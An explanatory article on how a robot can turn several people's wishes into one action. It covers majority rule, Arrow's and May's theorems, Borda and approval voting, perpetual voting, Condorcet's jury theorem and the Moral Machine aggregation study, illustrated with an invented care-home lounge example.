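# How a robot can decide among several people: majority rule, social evaluation, game theory and behavioural economics

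## What does a robot have to settle when several people are involved?

Robots that work in homes, hospital wards, shops and streets often have to act while the people around them want different things. For example, a delivery robot carrying an urgent package may reach an elevator where somebody is already waiting. The recipient wants the robot to take the next ride, but the person waiting presumably wants that ride too. Robohub's April 2014 article *What should a robot do* describes a survey with cases like this, including one in which the robot finds a wheelchair user already inside the elevator. Even with a perfect map of the building and perfect recognition of everybody in it, a robot would still need a rule for turning several people's wishes or claims into one action.

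Scholars studied such rules long before robotics began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines its subject as the study of collective decision procedures. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the field in 18th-century France with rival voting systems, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen gave it most of its modern form.

### Where the list of four methods comes from

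*Decision-Making of Agent based on Robot Ethics and Empathy* (Tao, 2023), a doctoral thesis from the Saitama Institute of Technology in Japan, names four candidate methods in a single sentence: majority rule, priorities based on social evaluation, game theory and behavioural economics. Under majority rule, the robot takes whichever of two options more people prefer. Game theory studies situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Behavioural economics studies how people actually choose, including where they depart from the consistent, calculating choices that textbook economics assumes.

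Tao supports the sentence with three books, none of them about robots: Saeki's 1980 introduction to social decision theory, and introductions to behavioural economics by Motterlini and by Tsutsui and colleagues. None of the titles mentions game theory. According to Nakai, in *Social Decision Considering Subjective Feelings*, the main question of social decision theory is how to combine all members' opinions into a fair decision. In *決め方の論理* (2008), university slides that cite Saeki's book and share its main title, Nishizawa describes a social decision as the gathering of individual preferences into a preference of society, and warns that a majority vote does not always produce the best one.

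The list probably first appeared in Hashimoto, Tao and colleagues' *Decision-Making of Communication Robots Through Robot Ethics* (2021), the article on which the thesis builds. Its abstract does not mention the four methods, but its references include the same three books in the same order as the thesis, followed in both by Yamamoto's study of "atmosphere", the unspoken mood that governs many Japanese groups. These four matching citations are the only evidence that the list appeared there first.

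The list of four approaches is background and includes no ranking or test of them. Tao states that the study did not compare its own method, in which a robot picks its reply by estimating happiness and unhappiness, with any other, and leaves that to future work. The four approaches also serve different purposes. Majority rule is a procedure that a robot could run as it stands, while behavioural economics is a body of findings about people, which a robot could use to choose an action only after someone gave it a goal.

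Tao never defines the obscure item, "priorities based on social evaluation". Elsewhere in the thesis, a "social evaluation corpus" lists words with scores for the happiness and unhappiness they suggest for society, and "priority rules" place avoiding harm to humans ahead of supporting what those humans say. Neither is a method for deciding among people who disagree, so the phrase's meaning has to be inferred from related literature, where two readings fit.

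On one reading, the robot has to rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a voting method from a "social evaluation method", which a planner uses to rank possible states of society by desirability. In *社会的選択と本書* (2025), the Japanese version of a preface written in 2017, Sen writes that it is far from easy to form an overall social evaluation from people's differing preferences and priorities. He also counts the social priority of policies among the things a society must decide.

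On the other reading, the robot ranks people's claims. "Priority" then has its everyday sense of who goes first, and the social evaluation is a shared judgement about what entitles somebody to go first, such as need, role or order of arrival. For example, a hospital makes this kind of judgement when it treats the sickest patient before the earliest arrival. This reading is closer to ordinary speech, but the outcome reading fits Saeki's field better. The thesis is consistent with both, and a robot that works among people will need both kinds of ranking.

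### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Sometimes a robot has to choose one thing for a whole group, such as the music in a lounge with one loudspeaker, which everyone in the room will hear. Social choice theorists describe a solution to this task as an aggregation rule, a function that assigns a collective decision to every possible combination of individual inputs. The standard definition assumes a fixed set of individuals and a fixed decision problem, which matters more for a robot than for a parliament. Under this definition, majority rule among two people is formally a different function from majority rule among three.

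The situation in a lounge keeps changing. A nurse looks in, a resident dozes off, or a daughter phones to say that her mother cannot stand loud music. Before any aggregation rule can apply, somebody has to decide who belongs to the group and which options to include, because the rule does not determine either.

The robot's task in the elevator is different, because it has to choose whom to serve first. Everybody can have a ride eventually, but time is scarce, so the robot needs to rank people rather than pick a single option for all of them. Their preferences help very little, because nearly everyone would rather go first. If five people in a queue vote on who should be next and each votes for themselves, each gets one vote. To break that tie sensibly, the robot needs other facts, such as who is in pain, who arrived first, or who has the authority to give it orders. It must also treat people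 differently on purpose, whereas majority rule counts every vote equally, no matter who cast it.

When a robot moves among people who react to it, the value of its action depends on what they do. If a robot and a pedestrian approach the same doorway, going straight on is a good action only if the pedestrian gives way, and that depends partly on what the robot seems about to do. The robot therefore needs a value for each combination of its own action and the other person's, rather than a single value for each action, and a way to predict which combination will occur. Fuse (2021), in *Group Norm-Aware Robot That Obeys Implicit Rules in Human Groups*, studied a case of this type, in which one mobile robot shared a real space with several people and adapted to the distances that the group kept.

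One robot may face all of these problems within ten minutes. In a care home, it might pick an activity for the lounge, decide who gets tea first, and then steer between people using walking frames. A method that works for choosing the activity can be useless for deciding who gets tea first. The problems can also overlap. Once residents learn how the robot counts their answers, some may change those answers to get their way, which turns a simple group choice into a situation in which people react.

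### Five residents and three options

In an invented example, a care-home robot can offer the five residents in the lounge Music, Film or Quiet, but only one at a time. To choose, it might have to work with utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each option is for each resident. Higher numbers are better.

| Resident | Music | Film | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 3 |
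| Cleo | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Dev | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Eva | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A robot could collect much less than this, such as only each person's preference ranking, and still be able to decide. A preference ranking orders the options from best to worst without measuring how much better one is than another. Theorists usually require a ranking to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that somebody who prefers Music to Film and Film to Quiet also prefers Music to Quiet. Ana, Ben and Cleo all rank the options Music, Film, Quiet. Dev ranks them Film, Quiet, Music, and Eva ranks them Quiet, Film, Music.

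A robot can turn each person's utilities into a ranking, but it cannot recover the utilities from the ranking. For example, utilities of 6, 5, 3 and 600, 5, 3 both give the ranking Music, Film, Quiet. Ana and Cleo have the same ranking, although Film is worth one point less to Cleo. The rankings also don't show how strongly Dev prefers Film to the other two options, or how little Ana and Ben would lose by moving from Music to Film. However, a robot can get rankings by asking a simple question. To get utilities, it has to ask people to rate the options or infer the numbers from faces, voices or past behaviour, and each method has its own errors.

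### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose the robot has the full table. Switching from Music to Film lowers Ana's score by one point and raises Dev's by eight, but Arrow would have rejected the conclusion that the switch helps Dev more than it hurts Ana. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a position he took from the economics of his time. On this view, Ana's 6 and 5 show only that she prefers Music to Film, and neither can be compared with Dev's 9.

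The dispute becomes clearer once one separates the kinds of statement that a table of utilities might support:

- A level comparison sets one person's position beside another's. Eva with Music, at 0, is worse off than Ana with Quiet, at 3.
- A unit comparison sets gains and losses side by side. In a switch from Music to Film, Dev's gain is 8 times Ana's loss.
- A zero comparison says whether somebody is above, at or below a fixed point, for instance the point at which an activity is neither good nor bad for that person.

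Arrow accepted only comparisons of levels within a single person, such as Ana's comparison of Music and Film. Sen expressed the disagreement mathematically by asking which changes to the numbers preserve their information.

If each resident has a private scale, like a thermometer with its own markings, the robot may replace anyone's utilities with *a* times the old number plus *b*, where *a* is positive, *b* is any number, and both are chosen separately for each person. Multiplying Ana's row by ten makes it 60, 50, 30. Her loss from the switch is now 10 while Dev's gain is still 8, so the ratio of his gain to her loss has fallen from 8 to 0.8. If the old and new tables contain the same information, neither can show whether Dev gains more than Ana loses.

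If the residents' scales share a unit but not a starting point, *a* is the same for everyone but each person has a separate *b*. Maxsum, the rule of choosing the option with the highest total utility, still works in this case. Adding 20 to each of Ana's numbers raises the totals for Music, Film and Quiet by 20 each, so their order doesn't change. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person has the highest utility, depends on levels instead. Its choice stays the same under any stretching or squeezing of the scale, even an uneven one, that keeps higher numbers higher, as long as the same change applies to everyone's numbers. An uneven stretch can change the order of the totals, because it can enlarge one person's gain more than another's loss.

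Measuring each person's preferences more precisely does not remove the problem of combining them. Arrow's impossibility theorem states that, with three or more options, no rule can build a collective ranking out of individual ones while meeting five modest-looking conditions. Sen proved in 1970 that the result still holds when the distances between each person's utilities are meaningful but people share no common scale. A robot that measured every resident's happiness perfectly, but on a separate scale for each, would therefore face the same impossibility as one that knew only their rankings. Rules that satisfy the conditions do exist if levels or units of utility are comparable across people.

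An obvious fix is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. Ana's row becomes 1, ⅔, 0 and Eva's becomes 0, ¼, 1. The robot can then add and compare the scores, but only by assuming that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. In the original table, that gap is 3 points for Ana and 8 for Eva. After rescaling, it is 1 for both. If the original scores shared a scale, rescaling removes the information about how strongly each person cares, and a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

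The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects to this kind of scaling on moral grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a modest person who is content with cheap food and another whom only caviar satisfies. If both get their favourite, the scaling puts them at the same level of welfare, and it is far from obvious that this is fair. In a care home, the modest person may be a resident who has learned over the years to expect very little. A robot that relied on the scale would have no reason to offer this resident more, because very little is enough to put them at the top of it.

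How hard it is to compare people's utilities depends on what utility measures. If utility is pleasure, which only the person who has it can feel, comparisons are difficult to justify. They are easier to justify if welfare consists of things that other people can observe. A robot could meaningfully compare residents by how many hours they sleep, whether they can hear the film, or how long it has been since anyone talked to them. But someone must first decide which of these things count and how much, and residents may disagree about that too.

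The robot can hold a vote without numbers that are comparable between people, since voters often can't give more than a ranking anyway. But it needs such numbers to rank outcomes by how well they serve the five residents together. Adding up the columns of the table, or looking for the lowest number in each, treats Ana's 6 and Eva's 8 as points on the same scale.

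## When does a vote among the people present give a good answer?

If the care-home robot can offer only Music or Film, Ana, Ben and Cleo will vote for Music, and Dev and Eva for Film. Most people would tell the robot to play music. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved a theorem that supports them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, May placed four conditions on any rule for choosing between two options:

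- Universal domain means that the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who cast which vote. The robot may not count Ana's vote twice because she is its registered owner.
- Neutrality means that if everybody reversed their vote, the result would reverse too. The robot may not treat either option as the default.
- Positive responsiveness means that if somebody switches to Music, the result cannot move towards Film, and a tie turns into a win for Music.

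Majority rule meets all four conditions, and May proved that no other rule does. Any other rule for a robot's two-way choices therefore breaks at least one condition, which can be reasonable. A care home might let the robot play music after 9 pm only if four of the five residents agree. This breaks neutrality by favouring quiet, just as the presumption of innocence favours the defendant in court.

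Another argument for majority rule is based on its results. Suppose people get a utility of 1 when the decision matches their vote and 0 when it doesn't, and everybody is equally likely to want either option. By the Rae–Taylor theorem, majority rule then gives each person the highest expected utility. It also leaves the fewest people on the losing side.

However, this argument assumes that everybody has the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, total utility is highest if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. A voter's stake is the difference between their utilities for the two options. The stakes in choosing between Music and Film are 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben, 2 for Cleo, 8 for Dev and 2 for Eva, so Film wins by 10 to 4. The robot can weight votes this way only if everyone's utilities are measured in the same unit.

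### A third option can create a cycle

Suppose Ben and Cleo leave the lounge, and Eva goes off the film, so that she now ranks the options Quiet, Music, Film. Ana still ranks them Music, Film, Quiet, and Dev still ranks them Film, Quiet, Music. The robot compares the options two at a time:

1. Ana and Eva prefer Music to Film, so Music wins 2–1.
2. Ana and Dev prefer Film to Quiet, so Film wins 2–1.
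3. Dev and Eva prefer Quiet to Music, so Quiet wins 2–1.

Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem that Condorcet described in 1785. Whatever the robot picks, two of the three residents would prefer one particular alternative. A knockout contest doesn't help, because the option that enters last always wins, and whoever programmed the order has in effect made the choice. If Music meets Film first, Music wins and then loses to Quiet, but if Film meets Quiet first, Film wins and then loses to Music.

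Three people can rank three options in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle. If all are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, and it rises with more people or options. Real preferences often follow a pattern that makes cycles rarer.

The original group of five had one such pattern. Music, Film and Quiet form a line from loudest to quietest, and each resident has a favourite on that line and likes the other options less the further they are from that favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles cannot occur when everybody's preferences have this shape, called single-peaked. With an odd number of people, the middle person's favourite beats every other option. The five favourites, in order, are Music, Music, Music, Film and Quiet, so the middle one is Music. Eva broke the pattern when she changed her mind, because she then ranked Film, the middle option, below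 both Music and Quiet.

Temperature, volume and driving speed can also be ordered along a line. If five residents have single-peaked preferences about room temperature, a robot can ask each for their ideal and choose the third highest, and no majority would prefer another setting.

By Arrow's impossibility theorem, every rule for combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of five conditions. For the care-home robot, they would mean the following:

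- Universal domain: the robot has to cope with any combination of rankings, however odd.
- Ordering: it has to produce a complete ranking without cycles, so that it knows what to offer next if the projector breaks.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everybody prefers Film to Quiet, the robot has to rank Film above Quiet.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the robot ranks Music against Film may depend only on how each person ranks those two, and not on what anyone thinks of Quiet.
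- Non-dictatorship: there must be no resident whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Majority rule applied pair by pair fails only the ordering condition, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that relaxing this condition gains little. If the robot's strict preferences have to be transitive but its ties do not, any rule that keeps the other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. If all five residents had a veto, the robot would end up with a three-way tie, because there is no pair of options that all five rank the same way.

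A robot that only sets the temperature can safely give up universal domain, because the preferences it encounters are almost always single-peaked. For a choice between activities, most familiar voting rules give up independence instead.

### Three voting rules in the lounge

Under plurality, each person names a favourite and the option with the most first places wins. The Borda count uses each person's whole ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Approval voting lets people accept as many options as they like, and the option with the most acceptances wins. Suppose the five original residents accept everything they rate 4 or higher.

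| Voting rule | Music | Film | Quiet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 3 | 1 | 1 | Music |
| Borda (points) | 6 | 6 | 3 | Music and Film tie |
| Approval (acceptances) | 3 | 4 | 2 | Film |

Music also beats each rival 3–2 under majority rule. But plurality and majority rule can disagree. An option that 34% of a group rank first and the other 66% rank last can still win under plurality if the 66% split their votes evenly between two other options.

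Neither majority rule nor plurality measures how strongly people feel. Borda captures a little more because it counts the places between two options, but places are a crude substitute for utility. Ana loses 1 point of utility if she gets her second choice instead of her first, and Dev loses 5, but each of these drops is worth one Borda point.

Borda also violates Arrow's independence condition. If Eva came to prefer Film to Quiet, Film would beat Music by 7 to 6, although nobody had changed their mind about Music versus Film. If the robot dropped Quiet from the list, Music would win 3–2. This sensitivity can reward people for misreporting their rankings.

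Approval voting picks Film because Ana, Ben and Cleo find it acceptable, but the result depends on the lowest rating people will accept. If everybody accepted only options they rated 6 or higher, Music would win with three acceptances. If the minimum were 5, Music and Film would tie. If it were 3, all five residents would accept Quiet, and it would win. A robot may therefore get a different winner if it asks "Which of these would you enjoy?" instead of "Which of these would be all right?"

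If the robot can collect only rankings, it has to decide how many points each place earns. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, studied this question for people whose utilities come independently from the same distribution, with no option favoured in advance. To maximise average total utility, the robot should give each place points equal to the average utility that people attach to an option in that place. Borda is therefore the best scoring rule for this aim when those averages are evenly spaced. If the aim is to help whoever is worst off, the best scoring rule is veto, under which the option with the fewest last places wins.

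Even points that are best on average can make a particular group choose an option with lower total utility. In the lounge, the average utilities of first, second and third choices are 7, 4 and 2. With these as points, Music beats Film by 25 to 23, although Film has the higher total utility in the full table. Veto picks Film because nobody ranks it last, while maximin, which uses the utilities themselves, picks Quiet.

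### Groups of two or three

Many robots serve a couple or a small family. With two voters, majority rule produces a tie whenever they disagree, so it gives an answer only when they already agree. Four people who are each equally likely to want either of two options will tie 6 times in 16 on average. A robot that breaks ties with a fixed list favours the options listed first, which violates neutrality, while a coin toss does not. If the same two people disagree every evening, alternating between them gives each as many wins as a fair coin would on average, without long losing streaks.

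In a small group, one or two new people can also change the result. If two of Dev's relatives visit and want Film, Film beats Music 4–3, so the outcome depends on whether visitors get a vote.

Families face this problem with devices they already own. In *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of household energy use, a parent named Nicole asked whose instructions a device should follow when everyone wants to control it. She thought the family first had to agree on things like whether children should set the temperature in their own rooms. A better sensor could detect who was in the room, but the family would still have to decide whether a child's wish should count as much as a parent's.

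### When the same people keep losing

If the robot holds a new vote between Music and Film every afternoon, Dev and Eva will lose every time. Each vote meets May's conditions, but after a month the two will have had no influence. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) gives a similar example in which three of five friends always want French food and two always want Indian. A fair plan would send them to French restaurants 60% of the time and Indian ones 40%. Lackner proposes voting rules that take account of earlier results.

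One of the simplest gives each person a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the number of times they have already got what they wanted. In the lounge, it works like this:

| Day | Total weight for Music | Total weight for Film | Robot offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Music |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Film |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Music |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Either (a tie) |
| 5 | Depends on day 4 | Depends on day 4 | The one not offered on day 4 |

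Whichever way the tie goes, the residents get Music three times and Film twice. It matters that the formula counts wins. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) report in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* that Lackner and Maly (2021), in a second paper titled *Perpetual Voting*, showed that no rule whose weights depend only on the number of losses can guarantee proportional results, even when preferences never change.

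The win-counting formula doesn't limit how long somebody can go without a win. Unanimous decisions can also affect later disputes under this formula. If all five residents want cake on Sunday, that should not change who chooses the activity on Monday.

Perpetual Consensus was the only one of the eight rules Lackner analysed that was proportional, was unaffected by unanimous decisions and limited losing streaks. Under this rule, everybody's weight rises by 1 each round, and the winners together lose as much weight as there are people in the group. In the lounge, this produces Music, Film, Music, Film, Music, which returns everybody to their starting weight. Perpetual Reset, another of the eight rules, adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. With five people, nobody can lose more than seven rounds in a row, but the overall split may not be proportional.

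Someone can lose every vote without belonging to a fixed minority. Suppose a home has 15 residents and votes between two options each day. Eva always accepts only one option, two residents accept only the other, and 12 accept both. Eva's option gets 13 acceptances and the other gets 14, so she loses. If two different residents oppose her each day, she loses seven times in a week without clashing with anyone twice. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that simple approval voting permits this pattern for any number of rounds, given enough people. Always siding with whoever has lost most often doesn't reliably solve the problem, because somebody may still lose about half the time.

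They also found a rule that makes the fraction of decisions each person loses shrink over time, as long as clashes are rare. It raises a person's weight by a small percentage after each loss, then chooses the option that adds least to the total weight. No rule can do this for two people who always want opposite things, since one of them must lose at least half the time.

Taking turns is easier to explain than any of these formulas. If each of the five residents chooses for one day, the lounge gets Music three times, Film once and Quiet once. However, the robot ignores the other four residents each day, so it may miss options that nearly everyone would accept. In Lackner's simulations of only 20 decisions by 20 people, a rule that let people narrow down the options in a random order gave them a fair share of wins less often than most rules that tracked past results.

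Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, tested how fair people find such rules. They showed 284 participants restaurant choices for fictional groups of five, made by taking turns, majority, approval, highest total or other rules. In some cases, a language model trained on earlier human judgements selected a rule to suit the group, and its selections scored highest for fairness and for expected agreement within the group. Participants' judgements also depended on how opinion was divided, for example whether the group had one outsider or two rival camps. A robot may therefore do better to choose a rule to suit each group than to use the same rule for everybody. But these participants were judging fictional groups, and people affected by the choice may judge it differently.

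### Residents who are asleep, ill or away

Rules that track past results work badly when people miss votes. If the robot records an absent resident as having lost each time, somebody who spends two weeks in hospital can come back with enough weight to overrule everybody else. If it ignores absent residents altogether, people lose their influence when they are ill.

Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, tried giving each absent person a software delegate. The delegate uses the options the person accepted in the past, and features of those options such as cost, to estimate how much the person cares about each feature and how good an option must be for them to accept it. It then votes on behalf of that person only.

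The researchers simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, over 50 rounds. Absences generally made outcomes less fair under the rules that track past results. With delegates, fairness stayed relatively stable until people missed more than half the votes.

The simulated voters chose just as the delegates assumed, apart from random noise, so real residents would be harder to predict. The method also needs past votes to learn from, so it can help somebody who has dozed off, but not a resident who already could not vote because of advanced dementia when the robot arrived.

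### Fifty hotel guests and three televisions

In *Evaluating social choice techniques into intelligent environments by agent based social simulation*, Serrano, Moneada and colleagues tested voting over shared devices in a simulated hotel. Fifty guests with random tastes shared three televisions and chose among nine kinds of programme, voting again whenever someone joined or left the group at a television. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 time steps with each of 100 different sets of guests.

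The researchers measured average satisfaction as a share of the maximum, how often guests got one of their three favourite kinds of programme, and the longest time any guest went without one. Besides plurality, Borda and approval, they tested three less familiar rules. In range voting, guests score every programme from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. In cumulative voting, each guest has several votes to spread across programmes or concentrate on one. In "exchange of weight", a variation on range voting devised for the study, guests who want the winning programme must use a limited budget to compensate those who don't, so guests with unusual tastes build up influence.

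| Rule | Satisfaction | Longest wait (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| First to arrive decides | 57% | 208 |
| Plurality | 60% | 340 |
| Cumulative | 61% | 98 |
| Approval | 65% | 172 |
| Exchange of weight | 66% | 85 |
| Borda | 67% | 158 |
| Range | 69% | 165 |

Range voting also did best on the count of favourites. Its lead in satisfaction was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers measured satisfaction with the same scores that the guests submitted and assumed that everyone was honest. More surprisingly, plurality raised satisfaction by only three points over letting the first arrival decide, and its longest wait was much worse. (The paper's conclusion gives this wait as 304, which would still be the longest.) Approval came within four points of range voting on satisfaction and only asks people to say yes or no to each programme, which suits a robot that has to ask aloud.

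Sorting the guests helped more than most changes to the voting rule. When the system directed guests to the screen whose viewers had the most similar tastes, satisfaction under range voting rose from 69% to 79%. With sorting, even letting the first arrival decide gave 67% satisfaction, and the longest wait under cumulative voting fell from 98 steps to 28. If the care home has a second, quiet room, the robot might serve everyone better by inviting Eva there than by refining how it counts her vote.

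### When the group is judging a fact

A robot may also ask a group a question that has a correct answer, such as whether the physiotherapist is coming at three. Suppose each resident has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all three or exactly two of three residents are right is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. This rises to 84% with five people and 92% with eleven. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if everyone is more likely to be right than wrong and their judgements are independent, the majority is more reliable than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

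Both assumptions can fail in a care home. If each resident is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, so asking more people makes a correct answer less likely. If all five residents heard the time from the same nurse, their five votes contain no more information than hers. The robot may also influence the answers. The Centre for Deliberative Democracy reports, among early findings from its *Robots in the Room* project, that the presence of AI can shape group dynamics. To help keep the residents' judgements independent, the robot should therefore not share its own guess until everybody has answered.

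Robots can also vote among themselves about facts. In *Selecting judgment aggregation rules for NAO robots*, Ganesan, Slavkovik and colleagues (2012) had five small humanoid robots judge whether a sound was coming from inside a box. Each robot reported several observations, such as whether it heard a sound and whether it saw a box in that direction, and then drew a conclusion. A majority can support each observation but reject the conclusion that follows from them. This happens if two of three robots hear the sound and two see the box, but only one does both. Only that robot concludes that the sound comes from the box.

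The two methods disagreed in 30 of 50 trials. Voting on the observations and deducing the conclusion from them gave the right answer in 40 trials, while voting directly on the conclusion did so in 20. The first method's ten errors all occurred when the box stood in line with a sound source outside it, which the robots' tests could not detect. The jury theorem does not explain this method's success, because the observations were logically connected. The researchers' explanation was that the robots could read the observations directly from their sensors but had to infer the conclusion.

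*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes a way for a group of robots to identify faulty or malicious members, in which a robot that is unsure of its own readings can pass its vote to one with better sensors or a better record. This breaks anonymity, but on a question of fact there is good reason to give more weight to whoever is more likely to be right. Too much delegation can make the group less accurate, however. If five robots that are each right 70% of the time all pass their votes to one that is right 80% of the time, the group is right 80% of the time, whereas a majority vote among the five would be right 84% of the time if they voted independently.

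## Should a robot do what most of the public thinks right?

A robot often has to act when it can't hold a vote. A self-driving car with failed brakes has no time to ask anyone, and a delivery robot at an elevator meets strangers who will be gone within a minute. Designers can instead collect opinions in advance and let the robot apply them later. But most of the people who gave those opinions won't be affected by the robot's decision, and the robot may have to guess what they would have said about a situation they were never asked about.

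### Eight respondents and an elevator

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that wants the public to help design robots' behaviour, tried this with the elevator problem. Its survey varied three things: whether the robot's mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the elevator or waiting for it, and whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair. That makes 12 scenarios. According to Robohub, eight people ranked four behaviours in each:

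- yield and take the next ride
- stand by the elevator and do nothing
- announce the urgent mail, ask the person to get out, and take the elevator
- explain the urgent errand and ask whether the person is in a hurry

The researchers used these rankings to identify the behaviours respondents considered most and least appropriate in each scenario. A learning program then tried out behaviours, receiving its largest reward for the most appropriate one and its largest penalty for the least appropriate. It continued until it consistently chose the most appropriate behaviour. The researchers put the result into a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage. The robot identified the scenario closest to its situation and acted accordingly.

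When the mail was urgent, the robot started a conversation, and respondents thought doing nothing was the worst choice. When the mail was ordinary, the robot yielded, and they thought refusing to yield was the worst choice. Neither the wheelchair nor the heavy load changed the favourite, so a programmer could have written one rule for all 12 scenarios directly from the survey results: if the mail is urgent, start a conversation; otherwise, yield.

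Eight people can't represent the public, but their answer for urgent mail is interesting because it returns the decision to the person at the elevator. That answer doesn't settle what the robot should do if that person is also in a hurry.

Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, studied a similar conflict with 335 people, 93% of whom had no previous experience with robots. Participants first read either that a food-delivery robot would give priority to humans or that it would not always do so. They then watched videos in which they and the robot needed the same small elevator. Most accepted a robot that went first, and were willing to let it, if it asked politely and the text had prepared them for an assertive robot. Answers to a survey of elevator manners therefore depend partly on what people have been told to expect, and may change as robots become familiar.

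### From 1.3 million people to one decision

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied the idea to much harder cases. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose between two outcomes of a crash involving a self-driving car with failed brakes. For example, the car might hit a wall and kill its three passengers, or swerve and kill a man and his dog who are crossing on a red light. The system has four steps:

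1. **Collect choices.** The dataset contains 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. **Model each voter.** The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many people of each type are involved and whether they are crossing legally. For each voter, it finds the 23 weights that best explain that person's choices. An outcome's utility for the voter is the weighted sum of its numbers, plus some randomness because people are inconsistent. If one outcome scores 1 point higher than another, the model expects the voter to choose it about 84% of the time.
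3. **Summarise.** The system averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters into a single set.
4. **Decide.** In a new situation, the car scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the highest.

Noothigattu and colleagues justify the last step, which doesn't look like a vote, with a condition called swap-dominance. In the care-home lounge, Film swap-dominates Quiet if, for every ranking that puts Film above Quiet, at least as many people hold that ranking as hold the one with Film and Quiet swapped and Music left where it is.

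In the lounge, Film swap-dominates Quiet. Three residents rank the options Music, Film, Quiet, and nobody holds the same ranking with Film and Quiet swapped. Dev's ranking of Film, Quiet, Music is balanced by Eva's, which is Quiet, Film, Music. Any voting rule that treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking, can therefore choose Quiet only if Film ties with it. Neither Music nor Film swap-dominates the other, so plurality can pick Music while Borda produces a tie between them.

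Such disagreements don't arise in the summary model, because every outcome has the same amount of randomness around its average score. An outcome with a higher average score therefore always swap-dominates one with a lower average score. The outcome with the highest average would be a winner under plurality, Borda and most other familiar rules, so the car can choose it without counting votes.

However, the theorem applies to the summary, and the actual voters may still disagree. If the robot averaged the five residents' utilities, Music would score 3.8, Film 5 and Quiet 4.2. All of those rules, applied to this summary, would accept Film, although three of the five residents rank Music first. Averaging also assumes a common scale, which in this system depends on how consistently people answer. Because the model gives everybody the same amount of randomness, somebody who answers consistently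 tends to get larger weights, and so more influence on the average, than somebody who wavers.

Averaging seems to lose little. On 3,000 test cases, the summary picked the same winner as a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options, and 95.1% with ten. However, this test did not check whether the individual models were accurate, and they may be poor. In simulations with invented voters who had only 10 weights each, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% with 100. For Moral Machine, it had to estimate 23 weights per voter from about 14 choices. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out across voters.

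### What averaging does to a minority

A system can match the overall vote in nearly every case and still let one group lose most of its disputes. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined this with a simplified population in which a minority makes up a share α, below one half, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow, and only its direction matters because doubling every weight changes no decision. The angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If the options vary evenly in all directions, groups at 90° disagree on half of all choices, and groups at 180° disagree on all of them.

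Suppose a town surveys its residents about delivery robots on pavements. In this invented case, 70% care only about speed, and 30%, many of whom use wheelchairs or push prams, care only about free space. Written as (speed, space), the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1), which puts them at 90°. If everyone is honest, the average is (0.7, 0.3). This arrow lies 23.2° from the majority's, and the minority wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or 26%. That is less than its 30% share of the population, and the shortfall grows with disagreement:

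| Angle between groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority does worse if people report strategically. The majority can claim weights of (0.90, −0.43), as if free space were bad. The average becomes (0.63, 0), so the robots ignore space and the minority loses every dispute. In this example, the minority's best reply is still to report honestly, so the two reports form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither group gains by changing its report alone.

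Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. Whenever the game has an equilibrium in which neither group randomises, the majority wins every dispute. Such an equilibrium exists if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 155° for a 30% minority. At wider angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

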